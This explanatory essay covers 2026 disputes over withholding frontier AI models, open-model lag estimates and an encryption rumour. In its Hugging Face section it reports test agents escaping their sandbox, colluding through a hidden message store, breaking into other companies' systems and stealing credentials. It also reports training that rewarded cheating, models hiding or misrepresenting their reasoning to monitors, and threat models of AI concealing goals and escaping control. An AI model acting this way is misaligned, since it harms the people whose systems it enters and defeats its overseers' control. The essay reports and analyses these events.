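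Observers disagreed about the government's motives. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought to bar their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former administration adviser, who could not tell whether officials were targeting Anthropic or were extremely hawkish about security. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, thought Anthropic had only itself to blame because it had convinced a government that its product was a munition by describing it as one.

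Girnus's explanation suggests that disclosure can have a drawback. Anthropic's warnings in April probably helped banks and software companies prepare, but they may also have led officials to read an ordinary result as a sign of something exceptional. If Anthropic's tests are right, officials withdrew a model over abilities that other models on sale already had. Letting more people try Fable 5 would hardly have prevented this, since they could already try several of those other models. A government team able to repeat Amazon's test on those models before the directive went out might have prevented it.

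The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, though foreign members of Glasswing were still waiting for the model at the end of the month. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interfered more often with ordinary programming. In return for the government lifting the controls, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable future models and to tell them quickly about serious ways round its safeguards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

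OpenAI also faced government limits that month. Officials allowed it to begin a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). OpenAI complied but objected to government control of access as a long-term default, saying it kept the best tools from users. On 2 June Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary government vetting of the most powerful models. Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted a fixed procedure instead of case-by-case decisions. Anthropic alone had decided in April how long to withhold its model, but by late June the length of such delays also depended on the government.

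### The argument against delaying public deployment

In late June the AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published *Beware delaying public deployment*. The author, who was giving a personal view, thought that Anthropic should probably have released Mythos soon after training it. The main argument concerns future AI systems that could seize power, either for goals that no human has or on behalf of a few people. It runs roughly as follows:

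1. A company uses a new AI internally, where it does AI research and helps to build a more capable successor.
2. The internal AI largely determines the successor's goals. If its own goals are wrong, or if it serves only a small group, the successor's may be wrong in the same way.
3. By the time the company decides whether to release the successor, it is probably too late to intervene. Such an AI might conceal its goals during safety tests, influence the decision or escape, and competition would push the company towards release in any case.
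4. Delaying the release therefore removes little of the risk, but it widens the gap between internal and public models.

The author sees several problems with a wide gap. Capabilities may advance faster than society can understand them, and the few people with access gain power over everyone else. The public also goes without useful applications, including tools for safety research and for helping people reason and coordinate. The author guesses that limited access, such as Glasswing, provides few of these benefits. The author recommends that companies not delay public deployment unless they also slow development and internal use, and even that they release models nearly able to automate AI research to the public before using them for that research.

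The first step describes Mythos Preview fairly well. According to a passage from its system card in the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic used the model widely inside the company, often with more freedom and less human involvement than earlier models had. In rare cases the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task. Withholding the model from the public did nothing about this, although the 24-hour review in February was at least a check at the point the author cares about.

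Steps 2 and 3 concern AIs that can do AI research on their own and then outwit the people who test them. The author does not claim that Mythos Preview was such an AI, and sees no significant risk of global catastrophe from it. So the case for early release of this model rests on the ordinary harms of a wide gap, much as OpenAI's case for gradual deployment did in 2023.

Some of those drawbacks are hard to find in this episode. Policymakers learned about the model's hacking abilities because Anthropic told them. But Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, and the leaked draft also claimed large gains in programming and academic reasoning. The warnings and meetings were almost entirely about hacking. A programmer or a university that wanted to know what the model would mean for its own work had nothing to try until June. The author has a good point in this respect, since Anthropic withheld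 the whole model because of its hacking abilities.

The guess about limited access is less accurate for security than for public understanding. Mozilla could repair Firefox without the public having access to Mythos Preview, and the repairs made Firefox's users safer even if they never used the model. A programme with 50 members does little for broad public understanding, which is the author's main concern.

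### Misuse, rivals and the head start

The author concedes that delaying public deployment reduces misuse in the near term, but thinks the effect is unclear in the medium term and probably bad in the long term. Defenders might even do best against misuse for some years if companies always kept their public models well behind their internal ones. But the author doubts that companies would have the discipline to keep this up, expects it to be expensive, and warns that society would face a large jump in publicly available capabilities if they stopped.

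The concession covers much of Glasswing's purpose, because Anthropic was trying to gain months. Simon Willison, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), accepted the case for giving the software industry time to prepare. The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as harm. The author asks whether Mythos could cause a global catastrophe and thinks the risk is low. If criminals shut down a few dozen hospitals, that would not be a global catastrophe, but preventing it would still be worth a delay of some months.

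The value of the head start also depends on how quickly people fix flaws. If an attacker had obtained an equally capable model five months after the announcement and found the same open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported, about nine in ten would still have been exploitable, by Garrity's count. The same attacker would have done much worse against Firefox. The delay therefore gave a good deal of protection where an organisation could repair its own software, but rather little where volunteers had to. More money for maintainers might have added more protection than a longer delay. Later research on early access for defenders treats this trade-off formally.

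The author regards faster AI research as perhaps the biggest downside of public deployment. Rivals can use a released model in their own research or train their models on its output, which speeds up progress and shrinks the leading company's lead. The author guesses that the benefits outweigh this, but gives no estimate. But wide release prevents one company from becoming too powerful partly by helping its rivals, and that help also speeds up the race. A reader who fears a race more than a monopoly could accept nearly all of the argument and still prefer delaying release.

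The author acknowledges that a delay might also make it easier to slow internal use later. The June directive did restrict internal use at Anthropic by barring foreign employees from the models, but it lasted 18 days and the author doubts that it slowed development. In general, the controls of 2026 applied first to the public and hardly at all to the company's own researchers, which is the opposite of what the post recommends.

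With Fable 5, Anthropic avoids much of this conflict by releasing the model but blocking its most dangerous ability. The gap between internal and public models then stays wide only in cybersecurity. But legitimate defenders lose the ability too, unless the company can tell them apart from attackers. On 6 October Anthropic expanded a programme that verifies security professionals, with three levels of access, and moved Glasswing's members into it. Neither classifiers nor verification will offer any protection once someone publishes an open model of similar ability.

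## Unreleased models revealed by an attack and a rumour, July to December 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as planned, though a leak came first. Later in 2026, people learned about other unreleased models in less orderly ways. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which showed what unreleased models could do. In November, false rumours spread that an AI model had broken the encryption that protects online banking, and for several days hardly anyone outside a small circle could tell they were false.

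### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its AI agents could attack software. It had switched off safeguards that normally block such work, so that it could see the most the agents could do, and had tried to cut them off from the internet.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that some may have no known solution. Agents stuck on these tasks found ways onto the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers, and broke in to look for them. The break-in did not improve their scores, because they had misunderstood how OpenAI graded the test.

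OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they left one another messages in a shared software store and divided up the work. As many as 700 cooperated, according to ETN's Finnish news report *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. Most of the activity came from agents running an unreleased research model about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

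The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. They also broke into part of OpenAI's network, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets.

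Hugging Face had defenders, unlike the simulated networks on which the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos Preview. The defenders detected the agents and shut them out, but only after the agents had got far into the company's systems. The attack is therefore better evidence of practical ability than any simulation, though it concerns a different model. OpenAI found that the agents mainly responsible had used an exceptional amount of computation, which an ordinary criminal might not be able to afford.

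### Who disclosed what, and when

The public learned about the attack in stages, and OpenAI had missed several signs before it began.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message store, and agents going online without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, but on-call staff let the test continue |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI system has attacked it |
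| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack with its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 28 July | OpenAI adds that the unreleased model was a research prototype it never intended to release |
| 5 August | OpenAI describes the agents' message store at Black Hat, a security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and two research organisations publish theirs |

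On 16 July Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. It suggested that they used either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open model. The main culprit was an unreleased model, a possibility Hugging Face did not mention. Few companies know the range of available models better, so the omission suggests that not many people were thinking about unreleased frontier models.

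OpenAI disclosed its role the day after it made the connection. But the agents had been communicating since May, and the managers who dealt with an outage the agents caused in early July did not know about the message store or understand what it meant. Some insiders had seen the behaviour, but those who could have stopped the test had not understood it. The case therefore only partly fits the argument from sudden discovery, which usually assumes that insiders know what their models can do and outsiders don't.

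The harm came from internal use, the danger that the AI Futures Project had emphasised. A public release would not have made the test any safer. A long holding time was not the problem either, because OpenAI began the reinforcement learning for this model and several others in May and June. Little capability could have built up in it unnoticed for months or years.

The independent account is incomplete. OpenAI asked METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, to investigate only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Their 91-page report therefore does not cover the warnings of May and June or the break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The public has to rely largely on OpenAI for information about those events, although the company volunteered many embarrassing details.

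### Why Hugging Face used an open model

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms that its responders relied on a model with open weights, but only for part of the work. The company's monitoring system first detected the intrusion using language models that the company did not name. The responders then wanted AI agents to reconstruct the attackers' actions from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried hosted frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish responders from attackers.

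Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face says this let it do in hours what would usually take days. Running the model itself also kept the attack data and the stolen credentials inside the company. According to ETN, co-founder Thomas Wolf said in November that the team had tried several closed models first, and that people can quickly retrain an open model for such work.

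Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has a commercial interest in this account. But OpenAI (2026), which had no such interest, also wrote that Hugging Face was already using open models to reconstruct the attack when the two companies made contact.

Hugging Face said that its defence would have been slower if it had not switched models. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) overstates this by claiming that effective defence would have been impossible. The company also said that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to a programme that places fewer restrictions on trusted security teams. Having that access before the attack would probably have solved the problem of refusals, but it would not have kept the data in-house.

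The episode does show that a model well below the frontier can be useful against a stronger one, since reading a log is easier than breaking into a network. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, makes a related point with a mathematical model. If a developer withholds a model, each group must wait until it finds an adequate substitute, and what counts as adequate depends on the task. Suppose a group finds one at a constant rate λ per year. The chance that it still has none after *t* years is then

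*e*^(−λ*t*)

In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers, who can steal models or buy access through intermediaries, obtain substitutes for an unreleased model at a rate of 0.95 a year, and defenders do so at 0.70. After one year, 39% of these attackers and 50% of defenders would still have no substitute, so releasing the model openly would give new abilities to a larger share of defenders than of these attackers.

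Nobody has measured these rates, and choosing different ones could reverse the result. Petty criminals also gain almost the full benefit of a release, because they rarely find substitutes. For these reasons, Commey does not conclude that release is better. Still, the responders at Hugging Face were in the position the model describes, because restrictions on hosted models delayed them while the attacker faced none.

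Nvidia argued more forcefully for open models. On 27 July it announced the Open Secure AI Alliance to give defenders open frontier tools. The alliance's members and other companies, including OpenAI, signed a letter urging American policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied the same day that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He denied that openness necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and wanted rigorous testing before release to settle the question for each model. The attack partly supports both sides. GLM-5.2 helped the defenders, but an open model as capable as the attacking one would let anybody attempt something similar.

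### Pauses and investigations

OpenAI shut down the research model, encrypted its weights and barred its researchers from using it. The company also delayed major training runs, tightened internet access for its agents and held back its next model, GPT-6 Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices. Unlike most of the restrictions earlier that summer, these measures applied to the company's own research, where the danger had arisen.

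OpenAI also found that its training had probably encouraged the behaviour. During an earlier run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and some earned rewards for doing so. Without the attack, OpenAI might not have reviewed its training records in such detail. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during tests.

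Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states asked the company to preserve documents. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September. At the end of that month, an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, was investigating the leading AI companies. Axios reported that the FTC's inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the attack can't have been the original reason for it.

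OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself, went further in a series of public lectures. He argued that the attack unfolded almost as an attempt by AI systems to seize power would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or try to take over completely. Those are large exceptions, but he is right that the agents acquired access and credentials well beyond what their task required, and that some stopped working on their own tasks to help the group.

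### Staff who doubt their models can be released

By November, unreleased models were also attracting attention for mathematical results that the public could read, although it could not use the models themselves. In September an OpenAI system had solved a problem that carried a million-dollar prize, and OpenAI later published solutions to hundreds of other problems. An Anthropic mathematician then presented a proof, produced with a research version of Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven for more than 150 years. At the end of November journalists were still calling it a claimed proof.

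*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. Mills cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said that both companies had models far more powerful than anything on sale and that these models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them. Some employees thought the companies should keep future frontier models for internal use, and others thought they should stop training new ones.

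OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Presumably referring to the same delay, Amodei later said Anthropic had postponed training its next leading model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*.

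The report has too many sources to be easily dismissed as the view of a few unhappy employees. But worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist, and outsiders cannot check a claim that a model is far more powerful if they are not allowed to use it. The attack on Hugging Face makes the claims about containment more believable, and so do the companies' replies, since neither company denied having such models.

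If companies kept their strongest models for internal use only, a temporary delay in release would become permanent. In one version Mills describes, companies sell products built with these models but don't give customers the models themselves. The public would then see many of the results, as it already did in mathematics, but would struggle to judge what else the models could do. Anthropic's remark about internal models also applies to this proposal, because OpenAI never meant to release the model that attacked Hugging Face.

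### How the rumours about encryption spread

Two days after the Axios report, a rumour about a secret ability related to encryption reached the press. RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from the product is extremely hard. Existing computers would need trillions of years to recover the primes for RSA-2048, where the product is 2,048 binary digits long. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to speed up certain calculations, could do it quickly.

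Nobody has yet built such a machine. But spies can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them once one exists, so governments and companies are moving to "post-quantum" methods. Two of the new American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

Anthropic privately shared some findings about lattices with several cryptographers on 16 November, as Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption* reports. Around the same time, researchers who attended a workshop at MIT heard that a result existed. Rumours built over the next two weeks and centred on RSA, which the findings did not concern. On 23 November other researchers published a paper on using AI to make a theoretical quantum attack on RSA-2048 more efficient. That paper may have added to the confusion.

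On 26 November, *Nature* published a speculative story about a possible breakthrough, according to *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026). The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that a major result was coming but would not endanger any system in use.

His reassurance did not end the speculation. On Sunday 29 November Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the website of a new body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group. The site listed 21 respected cryptographers and promised a statement, but did not give the statement's subject. By midday the post had more than 1.9 million views, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). Weis explained that the group was independent and that his post was not an announcement. Elon Musk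 then spread the rumour further, writing that he had heard "from a few people" that a leading laboratory had cracked RSA-2048.

Metz reports in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that Anthropic's shares rose 15% amid the rumours. He does not say over which days, or how the rest of the market moved. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and newly listed shares often fluctuate a lot, so the rumours may have caused only part of the rise. If they did push the price up, investors were treating a supposed disaster for online security as good news for the company that caused it.

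Other institutions also reacted before they knew the facts. Hours before Anthropic published its findings, two members of Congress asked for a classified briefing on whether AI could break encryption, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the second-largest cryptocurrency, had already doubled the team that protects its protocol, though it cited the risk from AI in general. Some experts told CNN that the lack of information had caused undue panic online and in boardrooms, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

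### What Anthropic had found

On the evening of 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, reporting results that unreleased Claude models had found. One described a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. In theory it is faster than earlier methods, but only for problems far larger than those the standards use.

A method can be faster in theory but useless in practice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old method needs 2^*n* steps for a problem of size *n*, and the new one needs 2^(1000 + *n*/2). The new method's number of steps grows more slowly, so it is faster for every size above 2,000. At size 200, however, it needs 2^1100 steps, while the old method needs 2^200, which is already hopelessly slow.

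The review group called the real attack "galactic", a term for algorithms whose advantage appears only at impractical sizes. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports the group's estimate that breaking even the weakest settings of the standards would take far more than 2^1000 operations, or about 10^301. The observable universe contains an estimated 10^80 atoms. The group found no new attack for ordinary computers, and none on simpler lattices without the two standards' special structure. Anthropic's other three papers increased confidence in those simpler lattices.

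The result still surprised specialists. Anthropic said it had less long-term confidence in structured lattices. The review group expected others to improve the attack but could not say whether it would ever become practical. Human mathematicians had not yet independently checked the proofs. Anthropic had published versions that a computer can verify, but only AI models had compared those versions with the claims in the papers.

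The group advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum encryption, because a quantum computer could break the older methods with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It also recommended using the highest security level each application can support, combining methods based on different mathematics, and building systems in which engineers can replace one method quickly. Most of this advice was already good practice, and a bank that had followed it before November would have had nothing urgent to do.

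### The case for and against keeping the result private

Toby Murray, a computer security professor at the University of Melbourne, thought Anthropic had handled the disclosure badly. He said the result had no immediate consequences for online security, so "there was little reason to keep it secret for so long". The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left people like him to reassure cryptocurrency owners.

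There is a reasonable case for private review, however, because a result about encryption might be wrong or more dangerous than its discoverers think, and it is better to find out before attackers can read it. Checking can take much longer than discovery. In July Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview improved the best attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, after 60 hours of work. The model also found a better attack on a weakened version of AES, a common encryption standard. That took about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident in the method, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*.

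Compared with that, two weeks of outside review in November was not excessive. It also let the group publish its assessment on the same day as the papers, so readers did not have to rely on Anthropic's account of how serious the attack was. HAWK's designers withdrew their method the day after the July report, which suggests that specialists can respond quickly once they have the details.

Knodel wished that everyone had waited patiently for the disclosure. This is good advice for individuals, but planners can't rely on it, because people who hear that their bank's encryption may have failed are not going to wait. By late November, participants in a workshop, several reviewers and some journalists knew that a result existed, but very few knew what it was. The AES result had also stayed private for weeks, but accounts of the November scare mention no similar alarm in July. The combination of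 a secret and public hints about it seems to have caused the trouble.

Murray's and Kobeissi's complaints therefore apply more to Anthropic's silence than to the review. Once the rumours started, the company could have said that it had a theoretical result about lattices, that this did not affect RSA or any system in use, and when it would publish the details. An attacker would have learned very little from this. A statement might not have convinced everybody, since the speculation continued after Aaronson said part of this on 27 November. But he was an outside academic who did not name the company or the method, and a direct denial from Anthropic would have been more convincing.

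Chris Peikert, a member of the review group, proposed a more lasting remedy on 20 November, before the scare peaked. He wanted AI companies to let academic cryptographers test their strongest models, and to publish failed attacks as well as successful ones. If companies regularly reported their failed attempts to break RSA and how hard they had tried, a rumour of success would be less believable. A company could still hide a breakthrough by ceasing to report, but its sudden silence would be a clue.

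### Real and imagined abilities

The attack on Hugging Face revealed a real ability, and better public information would not have removed the danger. OpenAI needed to contain its agents and respond to its own alarms. The encryption scare was about an ability that did not exist. An unreleased model had found something new and surprising, and people who could not see the result imagined something much worse. Accurate information was enough to correct that belief.

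Earlier successes probably made the false rumour easier to believe. A model that might have proved the Riemann hypothesis might also have found a way to factor large numbers, and nobody outside the company could check without access to the unreleased model or its results. An open model weaker than the frontier would not have helped, because its failure to break RSA would have been almost no evidence about what a stronger model could do.

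Official statements after the scare left some uncertainty. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications, urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum encryption, and it still recommended lattice-based methods. In a joint statement with two other offices the same day, it said that recent advances in AI did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" to existing encryption. On 3 December Reuters reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Apple supported a coordinated effort to make the change, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Nobody had announced a practical break of RSA or the new standards by then.

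The government did not identify the discoveries behind its statement, or say whether they went beyond Anthropic's papers. The NSA's advice may have been routine, since an executive order in June had already called for faster preparation. But within two days of the papers, which should have ended the rumour, people were guessing about another secret breakthrough. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes the investor Nic Carter, who thought the agency might simply be worried about the lattice result, or that a laboratory might have found a faster way for ordinary computers to attack the older methods.

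## How far open and hosted models trail unreleased ones

During the encryption scare, people outside Anthropic could only guess how advanced its unreleased models were. A better estimate would need both the open lag and the holding time. Several groups measure the open lag, and most of their estimates for 2026 lie between three and eight months. Nobody seems to publish a comparable series for holding times, so the evidence is a few cases whose dates are public.

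### Counting the days

To find the open lag on a given day, one takes the best score of any open model, looks up the first day on which a hosted model scored at least as high, and counts the days in between. If *s* is the best open score on day *t*, and *T*(*s*) is the day a hosted model first reached it, then

lag = *t* − *T*(*s*)

Raschka applied this rule to the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The index puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag was 64 days. The lag grows by a day every day and drops when somebody publishes a stronger open model. Nobody had done so by 3 December, so it had grown to 93 days.

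The count measures how long ago the open models' current level was first reached. It doesn't predict when an open model will match Claude Fable 5.2, which led the hosted models with 368.

Epoch AI calculates the lag between open and hosted models for each day of a period and averages the results, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculates them many times from random resamples of the test results. An open model counts as level with an older hosted one if it scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. By this rule, the lag averaged four months between January and late May 2026. If the open model's best-estimate score has to be higher than the hosted model's, the average rises to six months. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

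Other estimates use different tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses Artificial Analysis's main ranking, the Intelligence Index. Mozilla fitted a trend to METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, but its result is close to Epoch AI's. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, used its own benchmarks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimate the gap in cybersecurity alone.

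| Date | Source | Measure | Open lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General index, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| April 2026 | CAISI | Set of benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | Intelligence Index, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
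| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| 3 December 2026 | Raschka | Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| 3 December 2026 | Raschka | Progress Index, Amazon Ergo (best American open model) | 177 days |

### Why the estimates disagree

A single model's measured lag depends heavily on the test. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on the Intelligence Index. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, AISI found it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and can't tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or couldn't keep a long plan going. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on AISI's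 short tasks but about eight months behind on CAISI's benchmarks.

The measured gap also depends on which hosted model is used for comparison. By Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that the model matched GPT-4 on a test of unusual programming problems more than a year after GPT-4 came out. The tests differ, but a strong open model can also overtake several generations of hosted models at once, which makes it very late compared with the oldest and only slightly late compared with the newest.

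Developers can also train a model on public test questions, either deliberately or accidentally, because copies have spread across the web. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, plausibly because the developers of open models work harder to raise public scores. It therefore warns that its estimate of the gap may be too low.

Artificial Analysis changed its Intelligence Index several times in 2026, and the gap between open and hosted models changed with it. In April, its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open models six points behind GPT-5.5. Mozilla's report, with data to 1 September, put the best open model three points behind the leader. Three days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, because the best models could no longer improve much on it. The company also added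 a test of office work with private questions, gave private tests more weight overall, and made further changes during the autumn. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* then reported 65 points for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a gap of 18.

Part of this widening is real, since Fable 5.2 is better than the models that led in September. But Tom's Hardware also found that Chinese models had lost ground on the added tests, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. On the fixed scale Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, compared with 95 days for Kimi K3 in July. By that measure, open models had moved slightly closer, at least until Fable 5.2 appeared, so the new tests probably account for much of the 18 points.

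The next table uses invented scores to show how changing only the index's weights can lengthen the lag. The last two columns give each model's total with the public test weighted at 80% and at 50%.

| Model | Public test | Private test | Total, 80% public | Total, 50% public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, six months old | 74 | 58 | 70.8 | 66 |
| Hosted, three months old | 80 | 68 | 77.6 | 74 |
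| New open model | 82 | 48 | 75.2 | 65 |

When the public test counts for 80% of the total score, only the newer hosted model reaches the open model's total, so the lag is three months. When the two tests count equally, the older hosted model also reaches it, so the lag is six months, even though the models are the same. Dropping a test on which every good model scores about 90% can also change the measured lag, because such a test brings all the totals closer together.

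The choice of release date causes smaller disagreements about the lag. According to UK AISI / CAISI (2026), Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Measuring to the first date instead of the second makes the lag eleven days shorter.

Closed models can be announced months before they are released. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 had narrowly overtaken o3 on Epoch AI's index by 27 January 2026, nine months after o3's release and thirteen after its announcement. Most estimates of the lag use the release date, which is sensible for comparing public models but leaves out the months when only OpenAI and a few testers had o3.

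### What a lag in months leaves out

A model can be months behind and still good enough for a particular job, including a harmful one. GLM-5.3 trailed by six or seven months in cybersecurity, but Epoch AI reported in October that the model had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, so the model did not have to find the flaws.

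AISI also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models it tested, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. People who download a model can retrain it for one purpose, so the lag may be shorter for a determined specialist than on a general test.

Most people can't run the largest open models at home. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched a given level of frontier performance within a year. People can also rent a server to run larger models, which need not be expensive. AISI estimated that, at the developers' listed prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek V4 Pro also achieved less.

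### Chips and distillation

The lag may grow in 2027, because most of the leading open models are Chinese and their developers are having more trouble getting chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia until the US Commerce Department tightened the rules. The region now has spare computing capacity, which suggests that the rules are having an effect. Reuters reported that Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), which develops the GLM models, had postponed releases for lack of chips.

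Huawei's chips are the main alternative, but they are much slower. The forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can do 35 to 50 quadrillion, depending on the kind of work.

Developers of closed models are also trying to prevent distillation by hiding their models' reasoning and looking for customers who collect answers in bulk. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and The Information reported that DeepSeek was struggling with such limits. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. It says Kimi K3's comparatively poor results on hacking lend the accusation some support. Distillation could explain those results, because a hosted model that refuses to write exploits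 gives an imitator few to learn from, but so could a shortage of suitable training data.

Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag of Chinese models could reach nine months, but does not explain how it arrived at that figure. A nine-month lag would not be unusual. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, both open and closed, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

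There are also reasons to expect a shorter lag. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents that carry out long tasks. At the start of each era, one company jumps ahead, and others then work out what it did. Open models took about half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. This comparison uses the first closed model of each era, which is easier to match than the best closed model of the day. It also dates from August, before Chinese developers' latest difficulties. But a published method still works if its discoverer later becomes more secretive, so chip shortages need not undo all of this progress.

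Export controls don't affect every open developer either. Amazon can buy the best chips, yet its Ergo was almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. American companies that can build a frontier model mostly choose to sell access to it, so the lag depends on their business plans as well as China's supply of chips.

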